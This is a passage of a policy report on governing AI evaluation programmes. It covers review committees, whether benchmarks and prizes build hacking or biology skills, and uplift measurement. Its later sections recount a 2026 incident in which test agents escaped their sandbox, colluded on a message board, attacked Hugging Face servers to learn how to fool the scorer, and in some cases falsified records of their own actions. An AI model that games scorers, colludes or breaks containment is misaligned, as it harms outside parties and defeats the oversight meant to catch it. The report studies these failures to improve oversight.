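Medicine has a well-established way to stop knowledge of interim results from influencing a trial's rules. In many large trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the drug. A data monitoring committee, usually a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, sees the interim results for each treatment group, but the trial's own staff do not. Under international guidelines on good clinical practice (ICH E6), the committee recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor, often a drug company, makes the final decision.

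The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance on these committees advises sponsors to keep interim comparisons from the people running the trial, because knowing them could bias how they run it. This also helps the sponsor if a different trial reports an unexpected side effect, because staff who haven't seen their own trial's results can change the study without anybody suspecting them of favouring the drug.

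These committees also agree on stopping rules in advance, because repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an effect. If researchers test five times as the data come in and stop at the first apparent effect, the chance rises to about 14%. Trials therefore set a stricter threshold for stopping early.

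A competition could copy the separation of roles. The staff who propose scoring changes would see no more of the standings than entrants do, while one committee member would see the full standings and check whether a proposed change altered their order. In the AI Cyber Challenge, that member could have scored the practice rounds under both versions of the accuracy rule and reported whether any team's rank changed. A programme can also copy the practice of agreeing in advance on what would justify a change.

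Other parts of the medical model don't apply to AI competitions. Unlike patients in a trial, entrants adapt their systems to suit the scoring. Trials record harm to participants, but a competition may harm outsiders without anyone recording it. Seven finalists are far too few for statistical thresholds, and a public leaderboard makes it impossible to hide the standings from staff. A safety committee will usually have to judge a rule change on the arguments for and against it, before any results are available.

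### A procedure for reviewing changes

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. Under it, a committee chosen by the developer approves any update at least two weeks before it takes effect. The developer publishes the update on the day it adopts it and keeps a changelog with links to earlier versions.

METR's template is not enough for an evaluation programme, because the public learns of a change only when it takes effect, which is too late for entrants who have to rebuild a system. The update process also has no emergency route and no provision for recording disagreement. No programme is publicly known to have a procedure that covers advance notice, emergency changes and recorded disagreement, but the cases above suggest what one might look like.

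Staff would first explain a proposed change in writing, in no more than a page. They would give the old rule, the new rule and the problem, and say who is likely to gain, what skill the new rule rewards, and whether it could expose anyone outside the programme to harm. The committee would vote only on changes that affect safety, but it would see a list of all changes. Otherwise staff could avoid review, perhaps unintentionally, by classing a safety change as a matter of fairness.

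Thirty days' notice seems reasonable for changes to scoring, tools or targets, since DARPA gave that much notice of its budgets and other practical details. Minor corrections could have two weeks' notice. New publication terms should apply only to later entries, because people may have entered believing that their attack methods would stay private, or that they could publish them.

Members who disagree with a decision should write down why, and the programme should keep the record. The programme could normally publish the dissent along with the change. If the dissent describes a danger in too much detail, the programme could publish only the vote and release the reasons later. Dissent is useful even when the majority was right, because the next committee can learn from it what to watch for.

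In an emergency, one committee member and one senior member of staff could jointly approve a temporary rule. It would lapse after seven days unless the full committee confirmed it, and the committee would review it afterwards even if the problem had gone away. This route should only make rules stricter. A programme can ban a target within the hour if it turns out to be a real company's server, but it rarely needs to add one that quickly. The ban may be unfair to an entrant who has spent weeks preparing for that target, so the later review can decide whether to rescore the round. Halting a dangerous test should not require a rule change.

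### Whether review is too slow for AI

Some organisers will object that AI changes too quickly for this kind of oversight. Players told Macaulay and colleagues that AI became much more capable in hacking contests around January and February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete doubles every few months. Rules written in the autumn may be badly out of date by spring, and a committee that meets once a month could easily make this worse.

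The objection has some force, but review is rarely the slowest step. DARPA issued its last revision 20 days before the scored round, so a committee that saw the draft when the teams did could have taken two weeks to review it and still finished in time. The beginners' contest had no useful AI policy because its organisers hadn't noticed what the models could do. An outside committee member who followed the field might have told them sooner.

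Programmes can also approve some changes before they need them. For instance, a programme could adopt a rule that the contest will split into separate divisions for people and AI agents if any publicly available model solves half of the practice challenges. The committee would debate this once, without time pressure, and staff could act on the day a model reached that threshold.

A small contest run by volunteers may find the full procedure too much work. If its targets are all artificial and it publishes no new attacks, a public changelog that gives the reason for each change is probably enough. It should find an outside reviewer before it adds a real target or a prize for previously unknown flaws.

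## Challenges that could build harmful capabilities

Scoring rules affect which skills entrants practise, but the earlier choice of which skill to test matters more. A prominent test of a harmful skill can make AI systems better at that skill, because developers work on whatever well-known tests measure. Prizes offer developers and others money for this work, and public tasks give them practice material.

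This argument shows only that the harm is possible. To decide on a particular challenge, a committee needs to know how much the test would add to what developers would do anyway, and there is little evidence on this.

### Whether developers follow the tests

In a 2025 essay, *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, Krier and Wang argue that developers direct their research towards what benchmarks measure, and they see this as an opportunity. They quote Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, as saying that "what we measure is what we get more of". Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, but a few committed people can launch an influential benchmark, so a cheap test can redirect a lot of expensive research. Krier and Wang want the US government to spend $50 million on a one-year pilot that would commission five tests in neglected areas, such as predicting which drugs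 will succeed in late-stage trials.

One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. No model scored above 2% when the test launched in 2024, and a few months later the best score was 25%. Scores are now close to the maximum. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the test, the part most comparable to the early figures, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, equivalent to 40 of its 41 private problems.

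Developers also advertise their scores on dangerous skills. OpenAI's opening description of GPT-6 Astra lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, beside the mathematics result. This is fairly good evidence that a company can come to want a high score on a hacking test.

### What a rising score leaves open

AI systems got better at nearly everything while FrontierMath scores rose, and they would probably have improved at mathematics even if Epoch AI had never created the test. The rise therefore doesn't show that the test caused the improvement. Even scores on safety tests tend to rise with general capability, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Causation may also run the other way, because people talk about a benchmark once models start to make progress on it. Krier and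 Wang's examples are all successes, so they don't show how many tests failed to steer anyone's work.

The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI released a version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so some of the later rise may come from the corrections.

One way to look for a causal effect is to compare a model's scores on problems its developer has seen with its scores on those it hasn't. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, but Epoch AI holds back some problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 52% of the set OpenAI held and 42% of the held-back set on the main part of the benchmark. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference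 was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access raised the score. However, this comparison can only detect training on particular problems. If FrontierMath had led OpenAI to put more effort into mathematics, scores on both sets would have risen.

It may be more useful to compare a model's progress in different fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but higher on software. OpenAI's model is relatively strong at mathematics, as we would expect if the company had aimed at mathematics tests, but a company might want a model that is good at mathematics for many other reasons. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to publish tests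 for some skills but not for similar ones, and then see which skills improved faster. No such study seems to have been published.

A test that models have nearly mastered also tends to get a harder successor. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes one from Epoch AI with 68 unsolved problems, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. This is sensible in mathematics, but if the skill is harmful, a harder version renews whatever incentive the old test provided to develop that skill. A committee should therefore review it as a new challenge rather than as routine maintenance.

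### What prizes and public tasks add

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has offered prizes for getting the best hacking performance out of AI systems. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two capture-the-flag contests that Palisade ran in March 2025 with the training company Hack The Box. The first had 20 challenges and 403 registered teams, nearly all of them human. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half the challenges. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, and the best of them came 20th overall. The second contest was harder and attracted 8,129 human teams. The best AI agent solved 20 of its 62 challenges, which put it in roughly the top tenth.

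The AI teams showed all this hacking ability for a total of $7,500 in prizes, but the money probably didn't matter much. The team behind the best agent, CAI, had already spent about 500 hours designing it, so even the whole prize pool would have paid only $15 an hour. Palisade also invited nine startups that build hacking AI, but none accepted, whereas CAI's developers came forward without an invitation.

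The first contest didn't build much new ability either. Palisade entered Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, with little more than instructions for this kind of puzzle, and it also solved 19 challenges, so the ability already existed. In the second contest, however, CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's version of Claude Code solved only 5, mostly because Palisade's set-up couldn't work with remote machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The software around a model can therefore make a large difference, and anyone who publishes good software of this kind gives that improvement to everyone with access to the model.

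Public tasks probably do more than small prizes to build harmful capabilities. Petrov and Volkov mention InterCode-CTF, a public hacking benchmark on which GPT-4o had scored at most 40%. Another team, which could practise on the public tasks, got 92% from the same model after five weeks of work. Capture-the-flag tasks are also convenient for training because a computer can check the answers, so a developer can let a model attempt a task thousands of times and reward each success.

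OpenAI was concerned that familiarity with older flaws had inflated its models' ExploitBench scores, so it built a version from flaws at most three months old. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and its predecessor's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may have been harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to familiarity. Still, GPT-6 Astra scored about seven times as high as its predecessor on the recent flaws, so its hacking ability had improved a lot.

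### The case for testing anyway

Developers can't guard against an ability they don't know about. Petrov and Volkov give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a test from Meta on which models exploited one common type of memory flaw only 5% of the time. Google's Project Zero then raised the figure to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. The first figure would have badly misled anyone who relied on it. By contrast, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its own tests and outside experts' assessments showed that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It launched a version that refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks.

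Developers may also build hacking skill into their models whether or not anybody tests for it. Hacking draws on the same abilities as programming, and companies have a strong commercial reason to improve those. If models that get better at programming also get better at hacking with little extra work, refusing to test for hacking does not slow the skill's development and leaves everyone unaware of the danger.

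Finally, defenders need many of the same skills. A maintainer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and may need a working attack to confirm that the repair holds. OpenAI planned to loosen Astra's restrictions so that defenders could do more of this work. In biology, many methods that could help someone make a weapon also help to develop vaccines and treatments. A programme that refused to test any dual-use skill would learn very little about the systems that matter most.

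This case is convincing as a defence of measuring harmful skills, but much less so as a defence of public leaderboards, prizes and released tasks. A developer can learn what its model can do from a private test, and nobody gains a reputation by winning one. But private testers miss things, as Palisade did when it expected agents to solve only half of its challenges. A reasonable compromise is to invite outside teams to a private test, pay them for their time instead of their rank, and give the results to the developers who need them.

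### SafeBench and its prize for a hacking test

SafeBench, a competition run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks that assess AI safety. Its announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, required entries to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the prizes would encourage progress in safety without encouraging general advances in AI. Entrants had to publish their code and data by default. If an entry dealt with a dangerous capability, the organisers would decide case by case whether to release the data.

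The organisers gave one of the three $50,000 first prizes to Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Two of the $20,000 second prizes also went to tests of dual-use skills. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws found in real web applications, and BioLP-bench measures whether models can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. Papers, code and data for all eight winners are public, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter that announced the results, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The special data rule therefore kept none of the winning datasets private, though the organisers may well have reviewed these three and found them safe to release.

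The prize for Cybench is defensible, because the US and UK government institutes and Anthropic had already used it to assess models, which is the purpose of a safety test. But one of the judging criteria was the potential benefit of progress on the benchmark, and it is hard to say what benefit progress on Cybench would bring. Developers make progress on AgentDojo, another first-prize winner, by building agents that resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, whereas a higher score on Cybench only means that an agent is better at hacking. The rule separated safety from *general* capability, but Cybench measures a specific, dangerous capability, so it is unclear how the rule applies.

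For each test, a committee could ask whether the world would be safer if every developer's model got the top score. The answer is clearly yes for AgentDojo. For Cybench, it depends on who has access to the models, so the case for keeping the tasks private is stronger.

Other test makers have set limits by subject. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, had about a thousand contributors and a prize pool of $500,000. It accepted questions from almost any academic field, but none about weapons. Its expert reviewers mostly checked whether questions were correct and difficult enough. The WMDP benchmark does cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but its makers filtered out sensitive material before releasing it. It is partly meant for checking whether a developer has removed such knowledge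 from a model, and for that purpose a lower score is better. This reverses the usual incentive, although anyone can still use the public questions to train a model to score higher.

### What triggers review in biology

Biology has had formal review of hazardous research for about fifty years. In the United States, biosafety committees check that a laboratory can run an experiment without infecting its staff or releasing something dangerous. Separate policies on dual-use research cover what other people could do with the results.

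Whether a biosafety committee must review an experiment currently depends mainly on the technique used. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires institutions to have a committee if they do NIH-supported work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Work on a dangerous natural virus can fall outside this rule if nobody alters its genes. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending review to all biohazards, including natural disease agents and toxins. Institutions would also have to keep a current list of committee members on their websites, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026). If METR were subject to such a rule, the current membership of its committee would be public.

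The rules on dual-use research have been much less stable. A 2024 policy combined oversight of dual-use research with oversight of pathogens that scientists have made more capable of causing a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), criticised the previous administration for insufficient oversight. The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late.

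*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies across the federal government and restricts research based on its likely outcome. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. A project can't receive federal money if it seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, and could seriously harm society. A project that only has the potential to achieve one needs review first. "Potential" means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

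The scientist makes the first judgement and signs a statement. If there may be a problem, an institutional panel of at least five members without conflicts of interest helps prepare an analysis of the risks and benefits. A single national body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared nothing to review. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

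Biologists dispute this trigger too. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members, both fair questions about any new committee. NIH's pause on research it flagged as potentially dangerous in 2025 was to last until the agency had written its own detailed requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). An evaluation programme should define its trigger before it starts stopping projects.

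### Why AI has no agreed trigger

The new biology policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to create or modify such an agent. For everything else, the White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. A test like ABC-Bench, which measures whether AI agents can do practical biology, would therefore probably not trigger review unless it involved dangerous laboratory work.

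AI developers and policymakers haven't agreed on which capabilities create the greatest biological risks, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Companies have their own thresholds. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI has promised to track whether models give novices meaningful help with biological threats beyond what they could get elsewhere, and Anthropic has promised to identify models that significantly help people use weapons of mass destruction. But the companies use different tasks and criteria, so their results are hard to compare.

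These thresholds also apply to models, not tests. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold affected how the company released the model. No similar threshold requires someone who creates a hacking benchmark to consult anyone before publishing it.

A trigger is harder to define for AI than for biology. A biologist can usually name the organism and the property that an experiment would change, but an AI skill is much harder to separate from related skills. Attackers and defenders, for example, look for software flaws in much the same way. Biology's rules also work because the government pays for much of the research and can withdraw the money. Evaluation programmes have many funders, and no single one could impose a common rule.

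A single programme can still adopt its own trigger, adapted from biology's definition. Staff would send a challenge to the committee if relevant experts would expect a non-trivial likelihood that it would help somebody cause serious harm. The help could come from the tasks, the winning solutions or the systems that entrants build. Staff would record their reason for not referring a challenge, and the committee would check a random sample of these decisions, perhaps one in ten. This would catch honest mistakes without requiring the committee to review every challenge.

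### Putting a number on uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple measure of uplift:

*U* = (performance of people with the AI system) / (performance of people without it).

The second group can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. If 5% of novices complete a task without the system and 25% complete it with the system, *U* is 5. Vaccaro and colleagues use this value as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. They would plan studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They also want a third condition in which the system works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything.

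The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how many people succeed. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a *U* of 5, although the second leaves far more people able to do harm. If nobody succeeds without the system, *U* is infinite as soon as one person succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues take this to mean that the system needs the closest scrutiny. In a small study it might only mean that one novice got lucky, so a committee should also ask for the raw success rates.

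When researchers replace a harmful task with a safer substitute, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar safe tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This is a weak test, since it can leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Whether the substitute also predicts performance on the harmful task is still a matter of judgement.

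### Five questions for four challenges

The arguments so far suggest five questions a committee could ask about a proposed challenge. How much would success add to what people can already do? Would the skill work on real targets? Who would see the tasks, solutions and scores? What would a prize reward? Could a safer task provide nearly the same information? No programme is publicly known to use this list, and the answers below are judgements about typical challenges.

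| Question | Software repair | Software exploitation | Laboratory troubleshooting | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Mostly for defenders | For attackers and defenders | So far, larger on a computer than at the bench | Unclear without a comparison with human writers |
| Real targets | Yes, if the software is real | Yes, especially with recent flaws | Uncertain, since good advice may not be enough | The people in the study are real targets |
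| Openness | Publish once maintainers have fixed the flaws | Keep the attacks private | Keep the questions private | Publish the size of the effect but not the best messages |
| Prize | For repairs that work | None for new attacks | For writing good questions | For spotting manipulation |
| Safer substitute | Supply the flaw and ask for a repair | Old flaws that users have already patched | Routine work with harmless organisms | True or trivial claims |

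Software repair is the easiest case, and a public contest with prizes seems fine. The main choice is whether entrants also have to find the flaws. Supplying the flaws avoids rewarding the search for them, but it makes the contest less realistic. The scoring in DARPA's final was a reasonable compromise because it rewarded both finding and repairing flaws but favoured repairs.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show why software exploitation is a harder case. Testing on old flaws is safer, but the results suggested that the model could exploit every flaw, whereas it exploited only 39% of recent ones. Using old flaws alone would have seriously overestimated its ability to attack new targets. But the test on recent flaws created a hazard, because the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI had to disclose to the maintainers. A committee could approve such a test if it is private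 and staff have a plan for disclosing new flaws. It should be much more reluctant to approve a public contest that pays for new attacks.

How much AI appears to help with laboratory troubleshooting depends heavily on what the test measures. On one set of specialised virology questions, the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering in their own areas of expertise, according to Chan and colleagues. But good answers don't necessarily make a novice competent in the laboratory. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access made slightly more progress on some steps. In another study, of computer-based work, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues also describe an argument that the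 laboratory studies understate the risk because practical know-how is less of a barrier than people assume.

These results support testing, because without them we would be guessing where the danger lies, but they don't justify a public leaderboard for virology advice. A programme could pay experts to write questions, keep the questions private, and share each model's results with its developer and the relevant authorities. It should also report results for different kinds of users. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. A study that recruited only novices might therefore miss the users of most concern.

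The committee shouldn't assume that someone else has already considered whether a tool should be openly released. In an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the AI biology tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, and there was no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. If developers had been restricting the most dangerous tools, we would expect those tools to be harder to obtain.

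Persuasion is different because the target is a person. Suppose a programme wants to know whether an AI system can change people's political opinions. Vaccaro and colleagues include designing misinformation campaigns among the tasks too harmful to test directly, so the programme would need a substitute. It could ask the system to argue for true claims that people find surprising, and compare the results with arguments written by humans. This would avoid spreading falsehoods, but persuading someone of a surprising fact may be very different from changing their vote. An institutional review board could protect the participants, and the researchers could explain the study's purpose to them afterwards.

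A contest for the most persuasive messages would be much worse, because it would pay people to get better at manipulation, and publishing the winning entries would make them available to anyone running a real campaign. A committee could reasonably allow the small study, refuse the contest, and suggest a prize for systems that help people notice attempts to manipulate them.

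## Tests that can do harm while they run

A hacking test can harm outsiders while it runs, because the AI system takes actions and may get out of its test environment, whereas a set of virology questions can do harm only later, if a person or an AI system learns a dangerous skill from them.

To guard against harm during a run, a programme needs to review the test before launch, monitor it throughout, and give someone the authority to stop it. Keeping the materials private does not prevent such harm and may delay its discovery.

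### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task requires an agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the test itself, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

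OpenAI calls this "routine testing", and its account of the weeks before the attack doesn't name anyone who approved the runs. The company had an internal Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes a group that recommends safeguards for deploying models, which is different from approving tests.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on outside systems, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software that the test environment relied on. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied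 four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another service.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents could produce a correct answer to any task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. Early coverage, including an article in Fortune (2026), had described the attack as a search for the test's answers.

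The test's design contributed to this behaviour. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Training may have contributed too. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards in training after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

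The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But more than 90% quickly joined in, among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. The investigators attributed this to a general inclination to help other agents and a belief that research into cheating would be useful to all of them.

### Who could have stopped it

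Staff had several opportunities to halt the tests before the attack, and each time they had some evidence that agents were misbehaving.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board's significance in early July |
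| 27 June | A security tool flagged unexpected network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

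The decision on 27 June was understandable at the time, though it is easy to criticise now. The responders had seen only internal activity, and the test was meant to have agents attack things. In a hacking test, a real break-in can look a lot like good performance, so someone has to write down beforehand which actions are part of the test and which should end it.

OpenAI's decision to restart testing on 7 July is harder to defend. It knew by then that agents had taken over part of its own systems, and no outsider was waiting for the results. It had followed good disclosure practice the day before by reporting one of the flaws to the software's developer, but it still went ahead with the tests. If restarting had required an independent reviewer's approval, OpenAI would at least have had to explain what had changed.

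OpenAI also learned about the damage late. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after.

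Stopping everything then took more than a week. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that somebody was still running. A person with authority to stop tests needs a complete list of what is running to use that authority effectively.

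### Six days on site

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour, so the incident is a useful test of independence as well as containment. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

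OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. The investigators could describe these terms publicly, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It removed some details about how it had trained the research model and limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. According to the published report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

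The scope was probably a bigger limitation than the redactions. The period under review included the 27 June decision to let the run continue, but none of the seven questions covered whether that decision was reasonable. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. The period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did and why, but it contains almost no independent assessment of the people running the test, which a safety committee would need most.

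Journalists noticed these gaps. Forlini pointed out that the outside team examined only a narrow period, and that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact prompt the company had given the agents. Axios contrasted the investigation's dates with the signs OpenAI's staff had spotted in May.

The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, were more positive. They thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. The extra data mattered a great deal because the original plan allowed only two days. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they raised the gaps in their data, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and they ended up with about 1,300. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting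 and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). No contract could have removed this limit. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The team didn't notice these agents lying but couldn't rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, although the cases the team found were small experiments.

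### OpenAI's safeguards by November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model's progress from training to public release. It divides this into three stages, according to a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation. Staff then use it for real work, and finally the public gets access. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

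Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce during research and uses teams of its strongest models to look for holes in the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) lists new paths to the internet among these teams' findings. The extra monitoring adds about 20 hours of computing to every 100, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

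The most relevant change for stop authority is a central system for tracking and halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. It works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. In July the company had needed days to find and shut down every version of one model family.

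But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced these measures, an agent in a training run sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job continued for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. It is unclear how much of that time was spent deciding to stop the job and how much was spent stopping it. A faster switch shortens only the time needed to carry out the decision. OpenAI has also partly addressed the delay in deciding, because the system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

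Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough, are less developed. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

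Better containment may not be enough for long either. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", since agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they still have the same motives. A committee should therefore ask how the model was trained as well as how it is contained.

### Decisions that stay inside the company

None of these changes lets an outsider refuse or stop a test. OpenAI decides whether the evidence is good enough for a model to move to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leaders could accept or reject the group's recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions, and it also oversaw the company's review of the July incident, according to OpenAI (2026).

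The company also decides internally whether to disclose incidents. Any employee can propose publishing one, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. This is a sensible way to surface problems that a manager might prefer to keep quiet. But Hugging Face staff would have no vote on whether to disclose a near miss involving its servers.

Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, but by then OpenAI may already have run its most hazardous tests without the usual safeguards. The four organisations that assess OpenAI from inside could see some of this earlier work, but their role is to assess and report, and they do not decide whether a test goes ahead.

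Governments haven't filled the gap either. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several oversight practices. The institute wants to help the industry agree on better practices and is not seeking to impose requirements.

### Lawsuits and the European exemption

American states responded first. Axios reported that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the case reaches trial, the warnings of May and June will probably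 matter a lot because they bear directly on what OpenAI could have foreseen.

Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers this kind of test. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Either reading seems arguable, because OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sealed environment but the agents took it into the real world.

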